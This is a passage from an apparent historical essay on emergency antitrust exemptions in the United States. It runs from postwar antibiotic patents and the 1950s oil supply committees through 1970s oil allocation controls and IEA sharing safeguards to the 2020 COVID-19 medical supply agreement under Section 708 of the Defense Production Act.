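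After the war, penicillin was cheap and everyone knew how to produce it, so companies could make little money from it. They searched soil samples for new antibiotics that they could patent, and between 1948 and 1950 Lederle, Parke-Davis and Pfizer each introduced one that worked against a wide range of infections. Shared knowledge of penicillin redirected the companies' research instead of stopping it, because they could keep the rights to new drugs.

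### The tetracycline cases

Tetracycline, one of these later drugs, is an example of how a private patent settlement could keep prices up. Pfizer and American Cyanamid, which owned Lederle, both claimed to have invented it. In 1954 they settled and licensed each other. Pfizer obtained the patent in 1955 and sued Bristol, which also made the drug, and Squibb and Upjohn, which sold Bristol's version. It then settled by licensing all three. For years the five companies all charged druggists $30.60 for 100 capsules, which cost less than $4 to make.

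The Federal Trade Commission brought a case against the companies in 1958. In 1961 the Justice Department charged Pfizer, Cyanamid and Bristol with conspiring to fix prices and exclude competitors. A jury convicted them in 1967, but an appeals court overturned the verdict, and a judge acquitted them at a second trial in 1973. The commission, however, found that Pfizer and Cyanamid had misled the Patent Office, and it ordered them to license the drug to other companies at a royalty of 2.5 percent. An appeals court upheld that order in 1968. The companies also paid well over $100 million to settle claims by buyers.

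The acquittal means the government never proved a price-fixing conspiracy. The five sellers could have reached the same price by watching one another, particularly since the patent kept cheaper producers out. Three of them, Pfizer, Squibb and Cyanamid's Lederle, had taken part in the wartime penicillin programme. But the charges concerned alleged agreements from the 1950s, and no court found that the wartime exchange had led to them.

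## Oil emergency committees from Iran to Suez, 1951 to 1957

The oil companies convicted in *Socony-Vacuum* had relied on officials' encouragement. By the industry's next supply crisis, in 1951, Congress had set out how competitors could get permission to cooperate. It passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950, less than three months after North Korea invaded the South. Section 708 allowed companies to make voluntary agreements at the government's request and protected them from antitrust claims over those agreements.

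### The 1950 provision

Under the original Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, the president or a senior official could encourage companies to draw up an agreement that served the act's aims. The official had to consult the attorney general and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, and then get the attorney general's approval. If the official asked the companies to carry out the agreement and found that doing so would contribute to national defence, nobody could prosecute or sue them for it under antitrust law.

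The attorney general could refuse an agreement, but the Justice Department did not think it could question whether the country needed one. Analytic Sciences Corporation's *Options and Cost of Improving Industrial Responsiveness* (1985), a study for the Federal Emergency Management Agency, quotes an antitrust chief explaining that the department only tried to minimize each agreement's harm to competition. The department usually wanted a full-time government employee as chair, an agenda written by the government and complete minutes.

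The government approved 24 agreements in about a year and 77 over the Korean War period. Many let military contractors share designs and parts. In others, steelmakers promised to give notice before raising certain prices, and banks agreed to discourage nonessential lending. Hundreds of industry advisory committees also met without antitrust immunity. In 1951 the Justice Department complained that industry had called some of these meetings itself and that officials had wrongly told members they were immune.

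### Replacing Iran's oil

In the spring of 1951 Iran nationalised the oilfields and refinery of the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, now BP. Iran had produced about 660,000 barrels a day in 1950, and its refinery at Abadan was the largest in the world. Exports almost stopped that summer.

Nineteen American oil companies joined a voluntary agreement to supply the countries that had depended on Iranian oil. Their Foreign Petroleum Supply Committee operated under the Petroleum Administration for Defense, a wartime agency in the Interior Department, and worked with a British counterpart. The companies pooled information on supplies, refineries and tankers, and planned how to cover shortages. For example, if one company had spare fuel oil and another had a free tanker, they could supply a third company's customers.

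The companies quickly replaced the lost crude oil. Between 1950 and 1952, production in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Iraq rose by roughly 900,000 barrels a day, more than Iran had lost. The committee was not responsible for all of this increase, because the companies that owned those fields wanted to expand anyway. Coordination was probably more useful for refined products, since more crude alone could not replace the Abadan refinery.

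The new supplies also weakened Iran's position. Its national oil company could have become a rival to the established producers, but the major companies would not sell its oil. According to *Establishing the American Presence in the Middle East*, part of a 1975 history by a Senate subcommittee on multinational corporations, they refused partly because BP threatened to sue buyers and won a case in Aden, and partly because companies with concessions elsewhere did not want to reward a nationalisation. The voluntary agreement made this boycott easier to sustain by helping Europe manage without Iranian oil, although it was not the cause.

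### Partners and suspects

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission objected to the arrangement because it brought together companies that the government already suspected of running a cartel. To move oil efficiently, the companies had to reveal where they had supplies and which markets were short. They could use the same information to divide customers or keep surplus oil off the market.

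The commission had decided in late 1949 to investigate the companies' international agreements, and the Justice Department had suspended its own inquiry to wait for the results. The commission's staff finished their report in October 1951, a few months after the supply committee started work. The government at first kept the report secret on national security grounds, but a Senate committee published most of it in 1952.

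Investigators traced the suspected cartel to agreements made in 1928. They alleged that seven companies, five of them American, controlled the main oilfields outside the United States, divided markets and fixed prices. In June 1952 President Truman ordered a grand jury investigation, which could lead to criminal charges. The Justice Department subpoenaed documents from 21 companies.

The State Department wanted the five American companies to help sell Iran's oil under a new settlement. In January 1953 it joined the Defense and Interior departments in asking Truman to end the criminal investigation. The departments argued that American oil operations were in effect instruments of foreign policy, and that calling the companies criminals would encourage other countries to seize their property. They preferred a civil suit, partly because it might never reach trial, which would mean fewer sensational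 disclosures.

The Justice Department replied that the cartel's arrangements were "in effect private treaties" among companies that put profit first, and that the government should make decisions about national security itself. It also warned that the companies could delay a civil suit for years. Truman ended the grand jury investigation anyway, telling the prosecutor that he did so reluctantly and only on General Omar Bradley's assurance that national security required it. O'Keefe found in a study of twelve cases that presidents play an important role in settling such conflicts.

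The Justice Department filed its civil suit in April 1953. That August a coup supported by the Central Intelligence Agency removed Iran's prime minister, Mohammad Mossadegh, and the State Department began assembling a consortium to run the oilfields. The five American companies, knowing how much the government needed them, told its negotiator that the talks would suffer if prosecutors actively pressed the suit.

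On January 21, 1954, the attorney general advised President Eisenhower that the proposed consortium would not in itself violate antitrust law. The suit against the five companies continued. Its main result was settlements with three of them between 1960 and 1963, and the government dropped its case against the other two in 1968. The civil suit was a slow way to attack the cartel, as the Justice Department had predicted.

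### Congress narrows the provision

By 1955 the Korean War was over and the government had abandoned most wartime economic controls. Representative Emanuel Celler, chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, wanted the antitrust immunity to end too. He argued that wartime exceptions encouraged monopoly. He also argued that the Cold War could last for decades, and that allowing immunity for that long would gradually repeal the Sherman Act.

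Congress kept Section 708 but restricted new agreements to exchanges of technology, materials, equipment and staff among companies making military equipment. It also told the attorney general to review existing agreements and let him cancel any whose harm to competition outweighed their value to national defence.

Analytic Sciences Corporation doubts that these changes caused the decline in voluntary agreements. Of the 47 military and miscellaneous agreements formed since 1951, 19 had ended by September 1955, as orders fell and shortages eased. But the amendment would have ruled out a new agreement for an oil emergency. The government could act in 1956 only because Congress had let existing agreements continue, including the one on foreign oil.

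### The closure of the Suez Canal

Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal on July 26, 1956. About two-thirds of Western Europe's oil passed through it. The American government prepared a plan under the surviving agreement. Finlay dates the plan to August 10 in *Letter From the Manager of the Government Relations Department*, written in 1967 for Standard Oil of New Jersey. The plan created the Middle East Emergency Committee, through which American companies could coordinate with one another and with European industry groups. A government official had to approve the committee's activities, and this approval brought them under the agreement's antitrust protection.

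Fifteen American companies were to take part in the plan. Attorney General Herbert Brownell reluctantly approved it, according to the New Zealand newspaper report *U.S. To Help Europe Make Up Oil Loss* (Press, 1956). He said he might have found parts of it objectionable in other circumstances, but that the available tankers could not meet Western Europe's needs without the plan.

Israel attacked Egypt on October 29, and Britain and France soon joined the attack. Egypt sank ships to block the canal, and saboteurs in Syria destroyed pumping stations on the pipeline from Iraq to the Mediterranean. Saudi Arabia stopped selling oil to Britain and France. Europe needed the committee by early November, but Eisenhower did not let it start work.

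Eisenhower was angry that his allies had invaded Egypt without telling him and used their need for oil to press them to withdraw. Officials also worried that Arab governments would retaliate against American companies for helping Britain and France. On November 16 the State Department asked American missions in Arab countries about coordinated supply efforts, according to papers published by its Office of the Historian. The next day an official urged the government to prepare for action within days.

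The government amended the plan on November 30, and Brownell approved the change on December 3, the day Britain announced its withdrawal. By then Europe had gone about a month without the coordination the government had designed in August. TIME's *OIL* (1956) reported that France had enough oil for only about two months. Individual companies had started to redirect shipments, since they did not need immunity to reroute their own tankers.

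### How the oil lift worked

Tankers were the main constraint. The voyage from the Persian Gulf to Britain was about 6,500 miles through the Suez Canal and 11,000 around southern Africa. The voyage from Texas was about 5,000 miles. The round-trip times below assume a tanker that covers 350 miles a day and ignore time in port.

| Route to Britain | Round trip, miles | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Persian Gulf through the canal | 13,000 | 37 |
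| Persian Gulf around Africa | 22,000 | 63 |
| Texas | 10,000 | 29 |

A tanker could therefore deliver more than twice as much oil from Texas as it could around Africa. But the company with the nearest free tanker might own no oil in Texas, and the company with the oil might have no customers in Britain. If the companies worked separately, a tanker might spend two months sailing around Africa while oil sat in Texas. Through the committee, they could match ships, oil and refineries.

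The companies sent more American and Venezuelan oil to Europe and diverted Middle Eastern cargoes that would otherwise have gone to the United States. American crude exports averaged about 32,000 barrels a day in 1955 and 138,000 in 1957, although the emergency lasted only the first few months of 1957.

Texas could have produced more from the start. The Texas Railroad Commission, a state agency, limited how much each well could pump, and many wells operated only about half the days in a month. The commission hesitated to raise the limits, partly because gasoline stocks were already high and independent producers wanted the large companies to buy more of their oil. The Harvard Crimson's *Eisenhower Asks Oil Shipments to Europe* reported that in February 1957 Eisenhower was still calling for more shipments and officials were explaining why the programme had lagged. The commission later relaxed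 its limits.

The oil historian Daniel Yergin estimates that by the spring of 1957 the emergency shipments were replacing almost 90 percent of the lost supplies. That was the programme's peak, and shortages were worse earlier in the winter. Britain rationed petrol from December to May. Rationing, existing stocks and mild weather helped Europe avoid a more serious crisis.

The committee probably helped the companies use the tanker fleet more efficiently than they could have separately, but nobody has isolated its contribution. Companies had already begun rerouting ships in November, and high prices in Europe gave them a reason to continue. The canal reopened in April 1957, and the committee suspended its work that spring.

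### The price rise of January 1957

On January 3, 1957, Humble Oil, a Texas subsidiary of Standard Oil of New Jersey, raised the price it paid for crude by about 35 cents a barrel. Other large buyers followed with similar increases. The average American price rose from $2.79 a barrel in 1956 to $3.09 in 1957. American wells produced about 7.2 million barrels a day, most of which never went to Europe. At that volume, an extra 30 cents a barrel cost buyers more than $2 million a day, or nearly $800 million a year.

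Two Senate subcommittees held joint hearings on the oil lift and the price rise. Senators wanted to know whether companies permitted to coordinate supplies abroad had also coordinated prices at home. An appendix to *Emergency Oil Lift Program and Related Oil Problems* (U.S. Senate, 1957) contains documents on the emergency committee, oil prices and the civil suit against the companies.

The price increase looked suspicious because it came a month after the committee started work, and the committee's chairman, Stewart Coleman, was an executive of Humble's parent company. Many Texas wells were partly idle, so the country had no general shortage of crude to explain the increase. Prices also stayed well above their 1956 level after the canal reopened.

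Each company could have had its own reasons to raise prices. The last general increase in crude prices had been in 1953, and drilling and labour costs had risen since then. European demand made it a good time for Humble to raise its price. Buyers announced their crude prices publicly, so other companies could see the new price and match it without discussion. The Texas Railroad Commission's limits on production also kept producers from pumping enough extra oil to undercut the increase.

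Even without an agreement on prices, the committee could have made it safer for a company to raise them. A company considering a 35-cent increase might lose customers to rivals with plenty of unsold oil, but rivals that had committed their surplus to Europe would be more likely to raise their prices too. The company could have used the committee's shared figures on supplies and shipments to judge which situation it faced. But the industry already published weekly totals for production and stocks, so it is unclear how much the committee's figures added.

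### The indictment and the acquittal

In May 1958 a federal grand jury in Virginia indicted 29 oil companies for conspiring to raise the prices of crude oil and gasoline. The voluntary agreement did not protect them from this charge, because no official had approved an agreement on domestic prices. The committee had only 15 members, so at least 14 of the defendants were not on it. This counts against the idea that the price rise depended on the committee, although its members could have coordinated first and the other companies followed.

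The case moved to Tulsa, Oklahoma, where Judge Royce Savage heard it without a jury. In February 1960, after the prosecutors presented their evidence, he acquitted the companies without requiring a defence. He said the evidence did not rise above suspicion, and that he was personally convinced of their innocence. The government could not appeal, because the Constitution forbids a second criminal trial after an acquittal.

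Given the judge's remarks, the verdict is hard to dismiss as a narrow failure of proof. After the indictment, prosecutors spent nearly two years preparing for trial and still could not produce convincing evidence of an agreement.

The court had to decide only whether the companies had conspired, not whether costs justified the new price or whether information from the committee had made Humble more confident that others would follow. A company that used such information to set its own price would not have committed the crime charged, but its customers would still have paid more. On the available evidence, the emergency gave the companies a good opportunity to raise prices, but the case that the committee enabled them to do so is much weaker.

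## Oil allocation by order and by treaty since 1973

In October 1973, during a war between Israel and its neighbours, Arab oil producers cut their output and stopped selling oil to the United States. World oil prices roughly quadrupled within a few months. The American government shared out scarce oil at home by telling companies whom to supply and at what price. It also signed an international treaty that instead relied on oil companies to redirect supplies together, as they had during the Suez crisis, but under much stricter supervision.

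### Frozen suppliers and controlled prices

The Emergency Petroleum Allocation Act of 1973 required the president to allocate crude oil and fuel. Congress wanted fuel to reach essential users. It also wanted to protect independent refiners and dealers, because the large oil companies could keep scarce supplies for their own refineries and filling stations.

Officials based the system on existing business relationships. Under the "supplier-purchaser freeze", a producer had to keep selling crude oil to whoever had been buying it on December 1, 1973. Refiners had to supply gasoline dealers in proportion to what each had bought in 1972.

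The government also kept price controls that dated from 1971 and divided domestic crude into tiers. "Old" oil, meaning a property's output up to its 1972 level, sold for about $5.25 a barrel. Output above that level was "new" oil and could sell at the market price, which was roughly twice as high. The tiers were meant to deny producers a windfall on existing wells while still rewarding them for drilling.

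Together, the freeze and the price tiers accidentally favored refiners with long-standing ties to old fields, which got cheap crude. Competitors that relied on imports paid double and could not bid for the cheap oil. In November 1974 the Federal Energy Administration, which ran the controls, tried to even out these costs with a system of entitlements.

### How an entitlement payment worked

A refiner needed one entitlement for every barrel of old oil it processed. The government issued entitlements in proportion to all the crude a refiner used, so a refiner with an average share of old oil received exactly as many as it needed. Refiners with a larger share had to buy entitlements from those with a smaller one. Each entitlement cost roughly the difference in price between a barrel of old oil and a barrel of imported oil.

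Suppose the country has two refiners, each processing 100,000 barrels a day. Old oil costs $5 a barrel and other oil $12, so an entitlement costs $7.

| | Refiner A | Refiner B |
|---|---|---|
| Old oil, barrels a day | 60,000 | 20,000 |
| Other oil, barrels a day | 40,000 | 80,000 |
| Average cost per barrel before payment | $7.80 | $10.60 |
| Entitlements received | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Entitlements needed | 60,000 | 20,000 |
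| Daily payment | Pays $140,000 | Receives $140,000 |
| Average cost per barrel after payment | $9.20 | $9.20 |

The payment removed the difference in costs, but it also subsidised imports, even though the policy began with an embargo. If Refiner B imports another barrel for $12, it receives 0.4 of an entitlement, worth $2.80, so the barrel costs it only $9.20. The owner of an old well can get at most $5 for a barrel, so he won't pump one that costs $6 to produce. The country therefore buys oil abroad for $12 that it could have produced for $6.

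### Queues, misallocation and small refiners

In a 1981 book on the controls, the economist Joseph Kalt estimated that refiners captured more than half of the money the controls took from crude producers. Consumers got only the rest, because fuel prices fell by much less than the cost of crude. World markets largely determined the price of the last barrel of fuel, and refiners had little reason to sell any of their fuel for less.

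When price ceilings did hold down gasoline prices during a shortage, drivers lost time waiting in line. Suppose a ceiling saves a driver 20 cents a gallon on 10 gallons, but the driver waits 20 minutes and values an hour at $6. The lost time is worth $2, which cancels the saving. The extra money from a higher price would have gone to someone who could supply more gasoline, but nobody gains from the time drivers spend waiting. Robert Deacon and Jon Sonstelie studied Chevron stations in California that price controls forced to undercut their neighbours in 1980, and found that drivers waited about 15 minutes for the cheaper gasoline.

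The allocation rules made the queues worse in some places. Stations on holiday routes received gasoline according to past sales, even though drivers had cancelled long trips and were filling up near home. H. E. Frech and William Lee found that the rules sent California's cities too little gasoline compared with its rural areas. A U.S. congressional committee noted that the rules had been in "almost constant change" during their first year.

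Small refiners did well under the controls because they received extra entitlements. For example, a refinery processing 10,000 barrels a day might get 1,500 more entitlements a day than it would under the ordinary formula. At $7 each, they would be worth $10,500 a day, or $1.05 per barrel processed, so the refinery could survive even if its costs were a dollar a barrel higher than a large competitor's. Investors responded by opening small, simple plants, some of which could produce little gasoline.

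In July 1975 Congress passed a bill that would have exempted these refiners from some of the entitlement requirements, among other changes to oil pricing. The White House budget office recommended a veto in a memorandum, *Enrolled Bill H.R. 4035* (1975), and President Ford vetoed the bill.

The number of American refineries rose from roughly 275 in the mid-1970s to 324 at the start of 1981, then fell to 223 by 1985. Many of the plants that closed were small ones that had depended on the subsidy, but demand for oil also dropped in the early 1980s, so the end of the subsidy does not explain every closure.

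The embargo ended in March 1974, but the controls lasted almost seven more years. The Federal Energy Administration described problems in applying the act to "a much changed supply situation". President Carter began phasing out controls on crude prices in 1979, and President Reagan ended most of the remaining controls by order on January 28, 1981, eight days after taking office. *After the EPAA* (1981), a law journal article, lists the few programmes that survived, including existing orders that made large refiners sell crude to certain small ones. Gasoline prices rose by about ten cents a gallon in the two months after Reagan's order and then began to fall.

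Allocation by order avoided the danger of a cartel, but officials had to choose customers and prices for thousands of companies, using sales figures that were soon out of date. Their attempts to correct one distortion, such as unequal crude costs, often created another.

### Sharing oil by treaty

In November 1974 the United States and 15 other countries agreed to share oil in an emergency and set up the International Energy Agency (IEA) in Paris to run the system. During the embargo, oil companies had decided how to redistribute the world's supplies without direct government involvement. Under the treaty, governments would decide how much each country should get, though they still needed the companies to move the oil.

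The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, described the system in *Unresolved Issues Remain Concerning U.S. Participation In The International Energy Agency* (1981). Sharing could begin when the group, or a single member, lost at least 7 percent of its oil supply. Each country then had to cut consumption by 7 percent, or 10 percent in a severe shortage, and draw on its reserves. A formula set each country's share of the remaining oil.

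GAO gave an example in which a group of five countries loses 9 percent of its oil. One country, which resembles the United States, normally uses 6 million barrels a day and produces more than half of them. After the disruption it has 5.625 million barrels a day, but its share under the formula is only 5.497 million, so it has to give up 128,000. Another country, which normally imports all of the 2 million barrels it uses each day, has 1.7 million left and receives another 93,000.

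Companies would first rearrange their own shipments. They would then offer to supply or receive oil, and a group of oil company experts in Paris would match these offers under the agency's direction. Governments would order companies to ship oil only if the offers were not enough. By 1981 the system included 47 companies, 21 of them American.

The American companies at first relied on a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act for antitrust protection. Congress wanted closer supervision and passed the Energy Policy and Conservation Act in December 1975. A new voluntary agreement took effect in March 1976.

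Section 252 of the act gives companies a defence in court instead of complete immunity. A company has to prove that it followed the rules and that its conduct was part of developing or carrying out an approved agreement. The defence fails if the other side proves that the company acted for the purpose of injuring competition. The defence covers international allocation only if the treaty requires allocation during an emergency that the president has declared, and each declaration lasts at most 90 days.

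### The safeguards one by one

The U.S. Code's *International voluntary agreements* requires a full-time federal employee to call and chair meetings held under the agreement. Congress exempted meetings of the agency's own bodies, which include the industry groups in Paris, from this rule, but a federal employee still has to attend them.

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission help develop each agreement from the start and monitor how companies carry it out. Either can propose an alternative that is less harmful to competition. The attorney general can change or revoke an agreement at any time, which ends the companies' protection for later conduct. However, the federal employee at a meeting does not have to come from either agency.

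Someone must also keep a full record of every meeting, with a word-for-word transcript where practicable, and a record of telephone calls and conversations outside meetings. Antitrust officials can see all of these records, and the public can see them after officials remove classified information and trade secrets. The records discourage improper discussions and could become evidence in a lawsuit.

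Companies also need a plan of action, approved by the attorney general, before they do anything more than prepare. The plan must describe the permitted actions as specifically as circumstances allow. Section 252 protects only actions specified in the plan or "within the reasonable contemplation" of it. To exchange confidential data, companies needed a further written approval, known as a clearance.

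The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission report to Congress and the president on how the arrangement affects competition and small business. They originally had to report every six months, but a 1995 amendment, recorded in the U.S. Code's *Standby Energy Authorities*, let them report at intervals they considered appropriate.

### A rehearsal in Paris

The agency rehearsed the system for six weeks in the autumn of 1976. Seven supply experts from companies including Exxon, Shell and British Petroleum worked with 31 companies to reallocate imaginary cargoes. GAO's *U.S. Oil Companies' Involvement In The International Energy Program* (1977) examined how well American officials monitored them.

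At least one American official attended each of the 236 formal meetings, some of which lasted only a minute. But the company experts made notes of 1,191 telephone calls and conversations with no official present, and indicated that about 171 of these might have involved confidential information. The monitors read the notes but usually did not check what the experts had actually said.

The records of more than a third of the formal meetings listed no one from the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission, only energy or State Department officials. The record-keepers did not always list everyone present, so the real share of meetings without anyone from either agency may have been lower. Four people at the commission worked part-time on the programme. Only one had previous experience of international oil, and none had received special training.

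The commission concluded that the programme was unlikely to have had significant harmful effects on competition during the period that included the rehearsal. This conclusion was almost inevitable, because the companies used altered data nearly 18 months old, did not discuss prices, and traded no oil. The commission had given the absence of real transactions as a reason to approve the rehearsal.

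The company experts said keeping such detailed records would be unworkable in a real emergency. Government monitors had doubts too. The commission's staff considered dropping the requirement to record routine exchanges, but found it hard to define which exchanges were routine. They also considered stricter rules, because a real emergency would involve about 20 experts instead of seven.

### What officials and auditors concluded

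The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission repeatedly reported that they had found no harm to competition. GAO attended several industry meetings for its 1981 review and saw nothing to contradict them. It noted that company lawyers kept their clients to the agenda, so government monitors rarely had to intervene. The monitoring was also fairly cheap. In 1979 the two antitrust agencies spent about 6,200 professional hours on the programme, which cost roughly $167,000 in salaries and travel.

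The monitoring caused delays and disputes. In June 1980 the IEA wanted companies to keep sending it confidential supply data. The Energy and State departments agreed, but the Justice Department doubted that an oil emergency existed or was about to begin. The companies' clearance to do so expired without a written decision. The Justice Department denied that it had vetoed an extension, saying it had asked for more evidence and received none. GAO did not take a side but thought officials should explain such decisions.

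Foreign officials and oil companies complained more strongly. One asked what use antitrust laws would be "when the West goes down the drain". Energy Department staff also thought the rules had hindered cooperation during a ten-week rehearsal in 1980. The Justice Department pointed to the agency's own appraisal, which found that the safeguards had not significantly impaired the exercise.

The antitrust agencies were more concerned about conversations that the safeguards did not cover. During the oil shortages of 1979 and 1980, IEA staff spoke to individual companies about supply problems in particular countries. Officials investigated whether companies had changed their shipments or stocks in response. They had found no harm by the time of GAO's report, but the American government still discouraged the IEA from using these conversations to influence supplies.

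### How often governments used the sharing system

The sharing system came closest to real use in the spring of 1979, after the Iranian revolution. Sweden had lost more than 7 percent of its supply and asked the IEA to start sharing. The agency's staff decided that Sweden had no real emergency and that its supplies would recover if it took steps such as raising its price ceilings. Sweden's situation improved. But oil prices rose 160 percent during the wider crisis, even though the combined loss of IEA members never reached the 7 percent threshold.

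Poor data could also have made the system hard to use. The agency's forecasts of available oil were wrong by an average of 4.2 percent between March 1979 and April 1980. An error that large could easily hide a 7 percent shortage or make one appear when there was none. In October 1979 the IEA judged the errors too large for meaningful oil sharing in an emergency.

When Iraq and Iran went to war in 1980, IEA members relied on informal consultations and used their oil stocks instead of the formal sharing system. In 1984 they adopted a plan for releasing emergency stocks together. The Department of Energy's *Voluntary Agreement and Plan of Action to Implement the International Energy Program* (1998) states that the sharing system had never been triggered. The IEA's *Oil security and emergency response* lists six collective actions from before and after 1998, none of which used the sharing system.

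| Year | Disruption | Collective action |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Gulf War | Plan to supply 2.5 million barrels a day |
| 2005 | Hurricanes Katrina and Rita | 60 million barrels |
| 2011 | Libyan civil war | 60 million barrels |
| 2022 (two actions) | Russia's invasion of Ukraine | 182.7 million barrels |
| 2026 | War on Iran | 426 million barrels |

These actions relied mainly on emergency stocks. A government can sell oil from its own reserve without asking competitors to divide customers or share their shipping plans. It can also order companies to release stocks that the law requires them to hold. Emergency stocks therefore removed much of the need for the cooperation that Section 252 was meant to protect.

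Congress did not extend the antitrust defence to plans for releasing stocks until 1998. Before then, the defence covered only the sharing system, so in 1990 and 1991 the IEA could not ask American companies for their views on its plan to release stocks. By 1998 the voluntary agreement had 11 American participants, about half as many as in 1981.

### The war on Iran

The war that began in February 2026 disrupted oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz, the route out of the Persian Gulf. The IEA called this the largest supply disruption in the history of the oil market. On March 11 the agency announced its largest release of oil stocks. The Oil & Gas Journal's *IEA launches record strategic oil release as Middle East war disrupts supply* gives the previous record as the 2022 total, which was less than half as large. The United States promised 172 million of the new release's 426 million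 barrels.

By July 21, members had released about 290 million barrels, according to Xinhua's *IEA warns of rising energy security risks amid Middle East tensions* (2026), an average of roughly 2.2 million barrels a day. Gulf producers had found other export routes, and the United States, Brazil and others had increased their exports. Diesel remained scarce because refineries had recovered more slowly than crude supplies. In October, *IEA to accelerate oil reserve release* (Abnett and Hansen, 2026) reported that members would release the remaining 100 million barrels faster and give priority to diesel.

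American companies kept advising the agency under the 1975 safeguards. The Department of Energy's *International Energy Agency Meetings* (2026) announced sessions of the agency's industry board in June, and one agenda included the American industry's response to the crisis. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could attend. Companies gave advice in these meetings but did not decide which countries would get their cargoes. In November the agency still described the conflict as the biggest threat to energy security in history, according to Euronews' *Iran conflict sparks historic energy security threat, IEA warns* (2026).

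### Good safeguards or little use?

Companies have never allocated oil under the safeguards, so the lack of proven harm is very little evidence of how well the safeguards would control real allocation. GAO thought the greatest danger to competition would come in an emergency, when companies would exchange current information and decide who supplied whom. The rehearsals left out prices and actual trades, so they could not test whether companies would use the system to favour their own customers or keep a competitor short of oil.

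There is better evidence that the safeguards helped control the exchange of information. From November 1978 to June 1980, companies gave the IEA real, confidential supply data under a series of clearances. The agency combined the figures before sharing them, so no company could identify a competitor's. Companies also had a strong reason to keep to the agenda, because they could lose their defence in court if they strayed from it.

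It is also unclear whether officials could keep the safeguards in place during a real allocation. Participants in a slow rehearsal found the record-keeping burdensome, and in an emergency they would have pressed officials to relax it. In 1981 officials proposed a more detailed plan of action for real sharing, but the attorney general did not add a second plan to the agreement until 1988, 12 years after the agreement took effect. Officials used similar safeguards in 2020, when medical suppliers had real deliveries to coordinate.

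## The COVID-19 supply agreement, 2020 onward

In March 2020, American hospitals began running short of masks, gowns and ventilators. Distributors could have coordinated to allocate scarce stock better, but competitors who divide customers risk prosecution. The government offered them two kinds of protection. The Justice Department issued letters stating that it did not intend to sue, the first about three weeks after President Trump declared a national emergency. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, the Korean War provision on voluntary agreements. Section 708 protected companies much more strongly than the letters did, but FEMA took almost nine months to publish its first working plan.

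### Section 708 as it now stands

Congress has rewritten Section 708 several times since the Suez crisis. In 1969 it removed the section's limit to military equipment. In December 1975 it adopted the basis of the present procedure, the same month it passed the safeguards for sharing oil. Under the current text, in Title 50 of the U.S. Code (War and National Defense), an agreement normally goes through these steps.

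1. **Finding.** The president finds that conditions exist that "may pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs". He can delegate this power to officials whom the Senate has confirmed.
2. **Consultation.** The official consults the attorney general and the Federal Trade Commission at least ten days before approaching companies, and needs the attorney general's approval to begin.
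3. **Drafting.** The official chairs meetings with companies and both antitrust agencies, after at least seven days' public notice. Anyone interested can attend unless the subject is confidential, for example because it involves trade secrets. Someone must keep a word-for-word transcript.
4. **Approval.** The official certifies that the agreement is necessary for national defence and sends a copy to Congress. The attorney general must also find, and publish the finding, that neither a less anticompetitive agreement nor the absence of any agreement could reasonably achieve the purpose.
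5. **Plans of action.** The agreement itself can be general. A plan of action sets out how companies will carry it out, and needs the same certification and finding.
6. **Supervision.** A federal employee attends the meetings at which companies carry out the agreement. The companies keep records that the antitrust agencies can inspect. Either the official or the attorney general can change or end the agreement at any time.
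7. **Expiry.** The agreement ends after five years unless both renew their findings. The limit was two years until 2009.

The attorney general has a larger role than in the 1950s. The required finding now covers whether the country needs an agreement, which the Justice Department did not think it could question then. A 2009 amendment lets officials skip the ten-day consultation, but not the attorney general's finding, if the president personally determines that an event that damaged critical infrastructure has made an agreement necessary.

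Companies that follow the procedure get a defence against criminal charges and private suits under federal and state antitrust laws. They have to prove that an approved agreement or plan covered what they did, and that they kept to its terms. The government must also have "actively supervised" the agreement. Until 1991 a company also had to show that it had acted in good faith. Now the other side has to show that the company acted for the purpose of violating the antitrust laws.

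Section 708 also gives companies a defence against some claims for breach of contract. For example, an approved plan might have a distributor send nursing homes in Ohio gloves that it had already promised to a hospital in Indiana. The distributor could argue that the emergency plan was the main reason it failed to deliver, though it would still have to limit the hospital's losses as far as possible. The hospital could then lose both the gloves and its claim for damages, even though it never agreed to the plan.

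Section 708 remains in force in 2026 and has no expiry date. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists it among the act's few permanent provisions. Most of the act is temporary and lapsed in October and November 2025. Congress later extended the temporary provisions to September 30, 2026, according to the service's 2026 report of the same title. A stopgap funding law signed in early September extended them again, as ASA's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11* reported. Another lapse would not repeal Section 708, but it could complicate new agreements because the act's definition of national defence is in a part that expires.

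### Nine months to the first plan

FEMA's *Voluntary Agreement Under Section 708 of the Defense Production Act* (2020) contains the text of the medical supply agreement and describes how the agency developed it. Day counts in the table start from the declaration of a national emergency on March 13, 2020.

| Date in 2020 | Step | Days |
|---|---|---|
| March 27 | Trump delegates his Section 708 powers for the pandemic | 14 |
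| April 4 | Justice Department issues its first letter to medical distributors | 22 |
| May 21 | FEMA holds a public meeting on a possible agreement | 69 |
| August 17 | FEMA publishes the agreement | 157 |
| October 13 | FEMA holds a meeting to start carrying it out | 214 |
| December 8 | FEMA publishes the first plan, for protective equipment | 270 |

The waiting periods in Section 708, ten days for consultation and seven for notice, account for little of this delay, and FEMA already had general rules for voluntary agreements. It received 34 public comments by June 5, then took more than ten weeks to publish the agreement and another 16 weeks to publish a plan. The agreement was only a framework. Companies could not start coordinating supplies under it until FEMA wrote a plan for a particular product, the attorney general made a second finding, and each company signed again.

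Companies could join only if FEMA invited them. According to MedTech Dive, a trade publication, the medical device makers' association AdvaMed asked in May to be a party, and FEMA replied that it would invite any relevant organisations. A FEMA fact sheet from January 2021 described future participants as organisations with "significant national capability and capacity". Choosing participants this way made sense for moving large quantities quickly, but it favoured large suppliers. Section 708 limits how far an agency can favour large suppliers, because it requires the participants to be reasonably representative of their industry.

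In May 2021 FEMA announced four more plans, for diagnostic tests, drugs, medical devices and medical gases (*Pandemic Response Voluntary Agreement Under Section 708 of the Defense Production Act*, 2021). FEMA's *Plan of Action To Establish a National Strategy* (2022) added a sixth in February 2022, extending the arrangement to the transport of healthcare supplies.

### What the companies could coordinate

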